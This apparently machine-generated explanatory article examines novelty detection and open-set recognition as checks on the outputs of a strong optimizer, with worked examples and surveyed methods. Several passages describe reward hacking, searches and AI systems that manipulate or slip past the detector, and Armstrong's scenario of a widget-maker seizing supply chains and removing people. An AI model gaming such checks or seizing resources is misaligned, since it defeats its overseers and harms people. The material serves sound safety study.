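# Open-set recognition as a check on outputs produced by a strong optimizer

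## The idea of checking an optimizer's output against human-made examples

Open-set recognition methods sort items into known classes and reject items that belong to none of them. Two closely related methods are one-class classification, which learns to recognize a single class from examples of it, and novelty detection, which decides whether a new item differs from a body of normal ones. Engineers mostly use these methods on inputs, for instance to keep a camera system from assigning a known label to an object absent from its training data. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend, want to use them on outputs as well. An AI system would design an object, a molecule or a plan, and a program would compare the result with examples that people made. Anything too unfamiliar would be discarded or sent to a human.

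*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates why one might check an optimizer's output against human-made examples. In its example, a system learns the concept "screwdriver" from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. Its designers would presumably like a fairly average one, but an extremely tiny one may be cheaper and easier to produce. If the counterexamples include no tiny screwdrivers, the simplest rule that separates the two sets need not involve size. The system can then produce something that counts as a screwdriver under that rule but cannot turn a screw. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk based on the same agenda, makes the same point with sandwiches, since minuscule, gigantic and toxic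 ones all technically qualify.

### Why optimization ends up at odd cases

Human toolmakers rarely make such things because they know what a screwdriver is for, whereas a search for the highest score is guided only by the score. Taylor and colleagues take their explanation of what such a search produces from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

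A search can push down variables that its objective omits because they compete for resources with the variables it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this in a model where people care about L attributes of the world, more of each is better, and a resource limit forces trade-offs among them. The system's objective covers only some of the attributes. If the optimization settles at a final state, every attribute outside the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so that state would not be final.

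Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two drop to zero. The sum being maximized rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total of all four falls from 20 to about 14.1. In the researchers' own run, which began with high diversity and well-being, the total first improved, then levelled off and fell, so early results would have looked encouraging.

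Revenue plus engagement quality is a *proxy objective*, a measurable score that the optimizer tries to maximize in place of what people want. A *strong optimizer* is a system that searches a very large space of possible outputs for those that score highest on some objective. An *over-optimized output* scores high on the proxy objective but is poor by the standards of the people who asked for it. A weak search may never find such an output. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the behavior that produces these outputs is known as reward hacking.

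Strong optimization of a proxy does not always end badly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the proxy as the true goal plus an error. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher proxy scores keeps improving the goal. If the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the error, each extra point of proxy score improves the goal by about 0.8 points on average. Heavy-tailed errors can undo this. With such errors, enormous errors are rare but still much more common than enormous successes, so an enormous score is most likely due to an enormous error. In the case they work out, where large errors also tend to occur when the goal is poorly met, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. Operators seldom know which kind of error they have, so they need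 evidence other than a high score to judge whether an output is over-optimized.

### Unfamiliarity scores, thresholds and false alarms

The idea is to treat an output's strangeness, compared with human-made examples, as evidence that something may be wrong with it. The *support* of human-made examples is the region of possible outputs where such examples occur with non-negligible probability, and an output outside that region is *off-support*. For screwdrivers, the support includes ordinary ones of many sizes but not one the size of a grain of sand. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, connects this idea to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Demski and Garrabrant argue that typical outputs avoid one form of that collapse, and that optimizing too hard produces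 outputs that are no longer typical.

A *detector* is any method that scores how unfamiliar an output is and flags the output if its score exceeds a *threshold*. Suppose a detector scores five ordinary screwdrivers at 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40, and two over-optimized ones at 18 and 60. With the threshold at 30, it catches the over-optimized screwdriver at 60 but misses the one at 18. It also flags the ordinary screwdriver at 40. Flagging a harmless output like this is a *false alarm*. Lowering the threshold to 17 catches both over-optimized screwdrivers but adds a second false alarm, the ordinary screwdriver at 20. Raising it to 50 removes the false alarms but still misses the over-optimized screwdriver at 18.

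Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad item above a random good one. Here, the two bad screwdrivers and five good ones make ten pairs. The bad screwdriver with a score of 60 scored higher than all five good ones, and the one with a score of 18 scored higher than three. The detector therefore ranked eight of the ten pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 80%. A detector that scored at random would get 50%, and a perfect one would get 100%.

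Anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) suggests one at which about 5% of ordinary items are flagged. *In or Out?* (2023) uses the equivalent threshold, accepting 95% of ordinary inputs, and counts how many unfamiliar ones get through. If an optimizer produces 1,000 ordinary designs and 10 over-optimized ones, that threshold yields 50 false alarms. If the detector also catches 9 of the 10 over-optimized designs, a reviewer has to find those 9 among 59 flagged designs.

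A detector can also have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested a simple method that treats an image classifier's low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 89.3%, but catching 95% of the unfamiliar images meant false alarms on 34.9% of the ordinary ones. When they also trained the classifier on a varied set of outliers, the AUROC rose to 97.8% and the false alarms fell to 9.5%. Detectors have changed since 2018, but their performance still looks better when reported as AUROC than as a false-alarm rate.

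False alarms do more than waste reviewers' time, because novelty is sometimes the reason for running the optimizer. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, describe this dilemma in protein design. Trusting a model too far from its data will probably produce useless proteins, but a designer who never leaves the data will find nothing new. An enzyme better than any in nature has to differ from natural ones, so a detector fitted to natural enzymes might well raise a false alarm about the project's best result.

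### Accident, by-product and selection

How much a detector's test results are worth depends on how the unfamiliar item came about.

An unfamiliar input may reach a detector by accident, because a sensor fails, the weather changes or a new product appears on the shelf. Most work on *out-of-distribution detection*, the wider task of spotting inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, concerns this situation. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that the test item in classifier benchmarks typically comes from outside the system. Fannjiang and Listgarten similarly distinguish shifts that researchers passively observe from shifts that a designer induces on purpose.

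The tiny screwdriver is different because its strangeness is a by-product of optimizing something else: it is tiny because small screwdrivers are cheaper to make. In protein design, for example, researchers train a surrogate model to stand in for laboratory measurements, then search for protein sequences to which the model assigns high values. *Beyond the training set* (2023) reports that the surrogate's error grew dramatically during such a search. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), by Fannjiang and colleagues, names the underlying problem *feedback covariate shift*: the training data shape the model, the model guides the search, and the search selects the item that now needs a correct prediction. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the general pattern extremal, because selection for a metric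 moves things into a region where old relationships no longer hold. The by-product may be very strange, but the search did not favor items that the detector would miss.

That protection disappears when an item reaches the operator because it passed the detector. Taylor and colleagues note that spammers rewrite their messages in response to how spam filters work. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern adversarial because it involves an agent with its own goals, but selection alone can have the same effect. Suppose a company generates 10,000 designs, 1,000 of them over-optimized, discards whatever its detector flags and builds the highest-scoring design that remains. A detector that catches 99% of the bad designs still lets 10 through. If bad designs outscore good ones, the company builds one of those 10. AUROC does not capture this risk, because it measures performance on bad items drawn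 at random.

*Search against the detector* is optimization in which passing the detector is part of what is rewarded or selected for. An operator who repeatedly discards flagged outputs and asks for new ones is selecting for outputs that pass, even without planning to. An AI system goes further if it deliberately manipulates the detector. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned proxy objectives by Leo Gao and colleagues, set deliberate manipulation aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that its findings might break down once models became capable of them.

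### Objects and plans

A detector can judge an artifact such as a screwdriver as an object, for example from a detailed 3D scan, but it can judge only what has been measured. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room but instead holds a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and puts a rock of the right weight on the scale. A detector that relied on that camera and scale would classify the result as an ordinary sandwich.

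A plan should be judged by its steps and their consequences. Taylor and colleagues contrast two plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. One rents computers to search through possible remedies, while the other fills the world with robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly but do great damage to the biosphere. Both plans might produce the same molecule, so inspecting the molecule would not distinguish them.

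*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, shows that a strange plan can produce an ordinary product. Armstrong first questions Russell's claim. A system told to make as many widgets as possible has reason to seize control of everything, but a system told to make exactly 15 might simply do its job, because 15 is an ordinary number. However, chance events could make the system miss its target. If it loses reward in proportion to the square of its distance from 15, its expected loss depends on both how far its average output is from 15 and how much its output varies around that average. It can always gain by reducing the variance, so it has reason to build excess capacity, take over its supply chains and remove people who might interfere, even though the 15 widgets would look completely normal.

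Judging a plan is also technically harder. Mittag and colleagues explain that a system's actions partly determine its future inputs, and that a transition between states can be faulty even when every state looks plausible. They tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of disturbance. Several detectors reliably noticed corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in how the lander responded to its controls remained difficult to detect. The researchers injected these faults themselves, and none was an over-optimized plan, so the results are evidence about judging sequences but not yet about checking a strong optimizer's plans.

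### Where people disagree

Taylor and colleagues regard anomaly detection as a useful component that could support the learning of "conservative" concepts, which admit little beyond ordinary examples. Critics reply that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to measure, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that many popular detectors instead measure a classifier's uncertainty or distances among its internal features. Others expect a strong enough search to find whatever the detector misses, much as image classifiers trained on deliberately misleading pictures remain vulnerable to new ones. Some would rather limit the search itself, so that the system stops once it has done the job reasonably well, before it reaches strange outputs.

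## One-class classification and novelty detection

One-class classification and novelty detection learn mainly from ordinary examples, such as thousands of ordinary screwdrivers, because nobody can collect a fair sample of everything that might be wrong with a screwdriver. The formal task is to find the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the ordinary examples' probability. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, call this region a *minimum-volume set*. The detector flags anything outside the region, including about 5% of ordinary items if the chosen share is 95%. The region has to be small because one that covered every possible object would also meet the 95% requirement, but the detector would never flag anything.

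The smallest region that holds a given share of the probability is the one where examples are densest. Suppose a region included a sparse patch and left out a denser patch of the same size. Swapping the two would put more probability inside without adding volume, so the region could then shrink and still hold the required share. The smallest region therefore contains every point whose probability density exceeds some cutoff, which makes it a *density level set*. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 95% region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the region shrinks to the most likely point as the required share approaches zero, and covers every point with nonzero density when the share is 100%.

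Estimating the density everywhere and then applying the cutoff usually takes the most data, according to the review, because it amounts to estimating every level set at once. Many methods instead estimate a single boundary directly. They also assume that bad items are equally likely to appear anywhere, in which case minimizing the region's volume lets fewer of them in. But an optimizer's failures cluster wherever the proxy objective is high, which may be inside the region.

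### Boundaries around the examples

The one-class support vector machine comes from Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. With only one class there is nothing on the other side, so the one-class version uses the origin of the coordinate system as a stand-in. It maps each example xᵢ to a point φ(xᵢ) in a space with many more dimensions, then looks for a flat surface with most of the examples on one side and the origin on the other. A direction w and an offset ρ define the surface, and the method chooses them as follows:

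minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the n examples.

The first two terms push the surface away from the origin. The last term penalizes examples left on the wrong side, and ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short. The detector flags a new item x if w·φ(x) is less than ρ.

The method needs only the dot products between mapped points, and a function called a *kernel* supplies these, so in practice nobody computes φ. With the common Gaussian kernel, the dot product is 1 for two identical items and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The detector takes a weighted sum of an item's similarities to certain examples, the *support vectors*, and flags the item if the sum is too low. An item unlike all the examples has a sum near 0, which puts it on the origin's side of the surface.

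The operator chooses the parameter ν, between 0 and 1. As Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep One-Class Classification*, ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors. With 10,000 screwdrivers and ν = 0.05, at most 500 fall outside and at least 500 are support vectors. These limits apply only to the training examples, so the detector may flag more than 5% of new ordinary screwdrivers.

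Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, used a sphere instead of a flat surface. Their method, SVDD for short, looks for the center a and radius R of the smallest sphere that encloses most of the mapped examples:

minimize R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Tax and Duin's method encloses the training data in a sphere and flags anything outside it. With a Gaussian kernel, this is equivalent to the one-class support vector machine, which separates the data from the origin with a hyperplane. The kernel maps every point to distance 1 from the origin, where a hyperplane can pick out the same points as a smaller sphere. Tax and Duin's method can also use counterexamples to tighten the boundary, which would help an operator who already has a few over-optimized outputs.

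Both methods depend heavily on which features describe the items and on how quickly the kernel's similarity falls off with distance. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (Hussein and Anwar, 2025) reports steady improvements in robustness and speed but lists sensitivity to parameters as an unsolved problem.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

For images, choosing features by hand is difficult. Deep SVDD, the method that Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to produce them. The network turns each example into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network's weights W to bring those lists close to a fixed center c:

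minimize (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights.

A new item's unfamiliarity score is its squared distance from c. The hope is that the network can bring ordinary items together only by learning what they have in common, so that other items end up farther from c.

The network can also reach a perfect score by ignoring its input. If every weight is zero, it gives the same output for every image. If c equals that output, every distance is zero and the detector is useless. Ruff and colleagues prove that this collapse is an optimal solution whenever training can change c. It is still optimal with a fixed c if the network has bias terms, which are constants added inside its layers, because these can produce any constant output. Activation functions with a nonzero upper or lower limit can have the same effect. The researchers therefore fixed c at the network's average output just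 before this training began, removed the bias terms and used activation functions without such limits. The collapse is an example of over-optimization, since the network gets the best possible score on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted.

These precautions rule out a constant output but do not guarantee useful features. Ruff and colleagues trained the detector on one class of images at a time and tested whether it could detect images from the other nine. Its AUROC ranged from 88.5% to 99.7% on handwritten digits, but on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 it ranged from 50.8% for birds, which is about chance, to 75.9% for ships. On frogs, the detector scored 67.7%, lower than the 74.7% of a one-class support vector machine.

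### Neighbors and reconstructions

Nearest-neighbor methods don't need a boundary because they score an item by its distance to the closest ordinary example, its distance to the kth closest, or its average distance to several close ones. How meaningful that distance is depends on the features. For example, Ruff and colleagues note in their review that when images are compared pixel by pixel, a dog can be closer to a cat with similar fur than some cats are to each other.

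Current image systems usually measure distance between features from a pretrained network. PatchCore, a widely used method, stores features of small patches from defect-free images in a memory bank and compares each patch of a new image with them. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version that splits an image into 784 patches and scores each patch by its average distance to the nine nearest entries in the bank. The image's score is its highest patch score, so one scratch is enough to raise it, even if averaging over all the patches could have hidden the scratch.

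Reconstruction methods measure how well a model can compress an item and rebuild it. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and tries to reproduce it. After training on ordinary items, it should rebuild those well and others badly, so the squared difference between input and output serves as the anomaly score. The width of the middle layer is hard to choose. A network that compresses nothing can copy any input perfectly, including a bad one, while a network that compresses every input to the same value can do no better than return the average training example. Ruff and colleagues warn in their review that even with a sensible width, an autoencoder may reconstruct some anomalies well.

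### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The older methods remain in wide use. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) lists nearest neighbors, the one-class support vector machine, isolation forest, and local outlier factor among the methods that are still competitive on tabular data. Isolation forest splits the data at random and measures how few splits it takes to separate an item from the rest. Local outlier factor compares the density of the data around an item with the density around its neighbors.

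Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, compared 14 methods on 2,446 tabular datasets, training on ordinary items only. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when false alarms outnumber correct ones. These are the average ranks of seven of the methods, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset:

| Method | What raises an item's score | Average rank |
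|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | The judgment of a pretrained network, with no fitting to the new dataset | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Low density under an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 4.88 |
| DTE-NP | Average squared distance to the nearest neighbors | 6.12 |
| Local outlier factor | Surroundings emptier than those of its neighbors | 6.20 |
| k nearest neighbors | Distance to the kth neighbor | 6.68 |
| One-class support vector machine | Low similarity to the support vectors | 8.15 |
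| Isolation forest | Few random splits needed to isolate it | 9.56 |

A method's rank typically varied by three or four places from dataset to dataset, so other methods often outperformed even the top-ranked ones. Deep SVDD was not among the 14 methods, but *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on OutFormer, includes it. On one thyroid dataset in that paper, Deep SVDD's AUROC was 55.0%, against 92.8% for nearest neighbors. On another dataset the gap was much smaller, with 91.1% against 93.8%.

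The best method depends on the kind of anomaly. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compared 17 methods on 47 datasets from ADBench, an older and smaller collection. Isolation forest ranked second and local outlier factor thirteenth. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, isolation forest ranked twelfth of 14 and local outlier factor tied for fifth. The two studies used different accuracy measures, which may explain part of the reversal. Ding and colleagues also argue that ADBench's outliers mostly resemble random noise added to every feature at once, so simple global methods find them easily.

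An operator who has never seen an optimizer fail does not know which ranking to use. Ding and colleagues' real-world anomalies include fraud, equipment faults and network attacks, none of which resulted from a strong search for a high score. For that part of the benchmark, they also kept only datasets in which a classifier trained on labeled anomalies reached an AUROC of at least 60%. This filter is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it excludes cases where the measurements contain almost no sign of the problem.

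### From scores to p-values

A raw score of 0.37 is hard for an operator to interpret. A *p-value* is easier because it is the probability that an ordinary item would look at least as unfamiliar as the one under inspection. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) connects p-values to minimum-volume sets. If density is the measure of familiarity, the minimum-volume set that holds 95% of the probability consists of the points with p-values of at least 0.05.

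When ordinary items follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, the *Mahalanobis distance* D leads straight to a p-value. It measures how far an item x is from the average μ, allowing for how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here S is the covariance matrix, which records those variations. For Gaussian items with d measurements, D² follows the *chi-squared distribution* with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared values drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The p-value is the probability that such a sum is at least as large as the item's D².

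Suppose longer screwdrivers tend to have wider handles, with a correlation of 0.8. A screwdriver two standard deviations above average in both length and handle width has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of about 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.11. One that is just as long but has a handle two standard deviations narrower than average has a D² of 40 and a p-value of about two in a billion. Neither of its measurements is remarkable alone, but a handle that narrow is very unusual on a screwdriver that long. Researchers also apply this distance to neural networks' internal features and to language-model responses, where the Gaussian assumption is at best approximate.

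*Conformal* p-values avoid that assumption. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any detector and set aside n ordinary items, the calibration set, that played no part in training it. With scores that rise with unfamiliarity, the p-value of a new item is

p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 2 of 99 calibration items score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. An ordinary new item is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 3% chance of being in the top three. A 5% threshold therefore gives false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary items, on average, however the data are distributed.

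That guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it and catch just 5% of the bad items. The p-value also cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so flagging items at a one-in-a-million level takes about a million calibration items. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but a company normally has only one, and its rate with that set may be higher. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that remain valid for most calibration sets, though detectors that use them sometimes miss more outliers.

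Sharing one calibration set also causes a problem when an operator tests whether a batch contains any outliers. The usual way to combine p-values, Fisher's test, assumes they are independent, but p-values from the same calibration set tend to be too high or too low together. Bates and colleagues calculate that, in large samples with three new items per calibration item, a test meant to give false alarms on 5% of clean batches gives them on 20.5%.

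### Why a search breaks the guarantee

The conformal argument requires the new item and the calibration items to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but an item that a search has picked out is generally not exchangeable with the calibration items.

Selection alone can break the condition. Suppose 20 designs come from exactly the same distribution as the human-made examples, and an operator builds the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy scores rise with unfamiliarity, that design is the least familiar of the 20. With a large calibration set, the chance that its p-value is 0.05 or less is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5% for a design picked at random. If the operator instead builds the design with the highest p-value, a false alarm is almost impossible.

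A strong optimizer does not draw its designs from the human distribution, so the detector may flag harmless new designs far more than 5% of the time. If the search favored designs that look ordinary, the detector may flag bad ones far less often than that.

Fannjiang and colleagues show how to repair a related conformal method, which gives a range for a designed protein's true quality instead of testing whether the protein is an outlier. They weight each data point by its probability under the design process divided by its probability under the original distribution. To compute the weights, an operator has to know how the search algorithm generates its proposals. The proof also requires every output the search can produce to have nonzero probability under the original distribution. The repair therefore can't be used for the strangest outputs, those that could never have occurred among the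 human-made examples, because the calculation would divide by zero.

### The center of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian

In high dimensions, the most probable point can look nothing like a typical example. Suppose 1,000 independent measurements each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each squared measurement averages 1, so the squared distance from the center averages 1,000, and a typical sample lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the center. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0. The density is highest at the center, about 10²¹⁷ times higher than at a distance of 31.6, but samples almost never land near the center because the region there has so much less volume than the region farther out. If the measurements were the brightness of 1,000 pixels, every sample would look like television static, while the center would be a uniform gray.

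A one-sided Mahalanobis test accepts the gray image. At the 5% level, the test flags any D² above about 1,075, but the gray image is at the center of the distribution, where D² is 0 and the p-value is 1. The formal task has the same flaw, since the minimum-volume set that holds 95% of the probability is a solid ball of radius 32.8 around the center. Nearest-neighbor distance also fails. With 10,000 stored samples, a new sample is typically about 41 from its nearest neighbor, while the center is only about 29 from its own. A one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also scores the center as more normal than a new sample, and a linear autoencoder reconstructs the center perfectly.

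Whether a detector should accept an item at the center of its training data depends on the kind of item. A screwdriver that is average in all 1,000 measurements is probably a good screwdriver, but the average of many images of static is a gray rectangle, which looks nothing like static. Generative models of images have a related problem, sometimes assigning higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of pictures than to the kind they were trained on.

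A two-sided test, which also flags distances that are too small, catches the center but can still miss very unusual points. For example, a point with one measurement at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero has a D² of about 1,000, the expected value for an ordinary sample. Other detectors that rely only on distance miss it too, because this Gaussian is the same in every direction. Yet one measurement is more than 31 standard deviations from its mean, the kind of extreme value that Russell expected from a search that leaves a variable unconstrained. Checking each measurement separately would catch it, since the largest absolute value among the 1,000 measurements in an ordinary sample is usually between 3 and 4. But that check would miss the long screwdriver with the narrow handle, whose measurements are unusual only in combination.

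## Open-set recognition

Human-made examples often come with labels, such as screwdriver, hammer and wrench, which one-class methods ignore. An ordinary classifier learns from the labels, but it has to give every input one of them. It computes a raw score for each known class, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits v₁ to v_N into probabilities:

P(class j) = exp(vⱼ) / Σ exp(vᵢ)

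A standard classifier assigns probabilities only to the known classes, and these always add up to 100%. If a classifier for three tools receives a picture of a banana, it still divides the full 100% among screwdriver, hammer and wrench.

Open-set recognition adds a "none of these" option to classification. In an example from *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), a system trained on handwritten zeros and ones has to tell them apart and also reject twos and threes.

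### Open space risk and openness

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the task its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They start with a linear support vector machine that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a plane. The classifier labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon may get that label too. The researchers call the region far from the training examples *open space*. The data give no reason to prefer one label over another there, so a system takes a risk whenever it accepts something from that region.

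*Open space risk* is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the system accepts item x as a member of the class and 0 if it does not. O is the open space that the system accepts, and S is a large ball containing O and the examples of the class.

Suppose a system recognizes screwdrivers by length alone. The screwdrivers in its training data are 10 to 30 cm long, and any length from 5 to 35 cm counts as near them. The only other objects in the data are nails shorter than 5 cm, so a rule that accepts everything longer than 5 cm makes no errors on these data. If S extends up to 305 cm, the rule accepts a range of 300 cm, of which 270 cm is open space, so its open space risk is 90%. Adding an upper limit of 45 cm reduces the accepted range to 40 cm, of which 10 cm is open space, and lowers the risk to 25%.

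Open-set recognition then means choosing f to

minimize R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data, including the known counterexamples, and λ sets how much that error matters. The choice has to come from a restricted family of functions. Otherwise a system that accepted only near-copies of its training examples would do perfectly on both terms and reject almost every new screwdriver.

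Scheirer and colleagues propose the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only what lies between them. In the length example, the second plane is the upper limit. With more than one measurement, though, the region between the planes still extends forever in the directions parallel to them.

The same paper introduces *openness*, a measure of how many unknown classes a system faces:

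openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system has to identify. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 classes, has to identify all of them, and is tested on those classes plus 1,000 new ones. With 2,000 test classes, openness is 1 − √(2,000/3,000), or about 18%. A fully closed problem has an openness of 0%. The formula depends only on the number of classes, so it gives the same result whether the unknown classes are easy or hard to tell from the known ones.

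### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) adapted these ideas to neural networks with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax step. OpenMax treats an image's whole list of logits as a point in space. The logits of related classes tend to rise together. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. An image with a high hammerhead logit and an unusual pattern among the other logits is therefore suspect.

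For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly, then measures how far each image's logits are from that average. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in the researchers' experiments). The fit estimates how far from the average a member of the class can plausibly be. Each class needs its own fit because some classes vary more than others.

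When a new image arrives, OpenMax takes the classes with the highest logits and multiplies each of those logits by a weight:

wᵢ = 1 − rᵢ Fᵢ(dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the image's distance from the average of class i. Fᵢ is the fitted Weibull probability of a smaller distance, which is near 0 for a typical member and near 1 for an extreme outlier. The factor rᵢ gets smaller further down the ranking, so the top class changes most. The total amount that the weights remove from the known classes' logits becomes the logit of an extra class, "unknown". An ordinary softmax then converts all the logits to probabilities.

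Suppose an item's logits for screwdriver, hammer and wrench are 10, 2 and 1. Softmax alone gives screwdriver a probability of 99.95%. OpenMax lowers the top logit if the item is far from the average screwdriver, and adds the amount it removes to the logit for "unknown". If it keeps only 30% of the top logit, the logits become 3, 2 and 1, plus 7 for "unknown", which gets a probability of 97%. If it keeps 60%, screwdriver is still the most probable class, at 86%.

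OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold. The threshold is necessary because an unfamiliar species of shark may produce a pattern of logits similar to that of a known species, but weaker. Bendale and Boult prove that their method limits open space risk, but they measure that risk in the space of logits. An image can look nothing like the training images and still have logits close to a class average.

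They tested OpenMax on 50,000 photographs from the 1,000 known classes of ImageNet, a large labeled collection, 15,000 photographs from 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images that other researchers had generated to get high confidence from a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. That figure combines the two kinds of unknown images, so it does not show how much OpenMax helps with ordinary photographs of new classes.

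### Softmax confidence, logits and energy

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a simpler detector that needs no class averages. It flags an input if the classifier's highest softmax probability for that input is low. This probability is a poor measure of how much to trust the classifier. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The detector still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher confidence.

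However, softmax loses information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the three logits are 12, 5 and 4 for an ordinary screwdriver and 5, −2 and −3 for an unfamiliar object. Softmax gives both a 99.9% probability of being a screwdriver, even though every logit is 7 lower for the unfamiliar object.

The *energy score* keeps that difference. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

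E(x) = −T log Σ exp(vᵢ/T),

where T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Lower energy means a more familiar input. The ordinary screwdriver has an energy of about −12 and the unfamiliar object about −5. In a real case from the paper, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave one of its own test photographs a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

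At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, and much of the signal therefore cancels in the sum. The *maximum logit score*, which is the largest logit alone, also avoids this cancellation.

Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence on six collections of unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, softmax confidence let through 51.0% of the unfamiliar images on average, and energy still let through 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six collections. An operator using a fixed threshold would therefore see a much larger improvement than someone comparing AUROCs.

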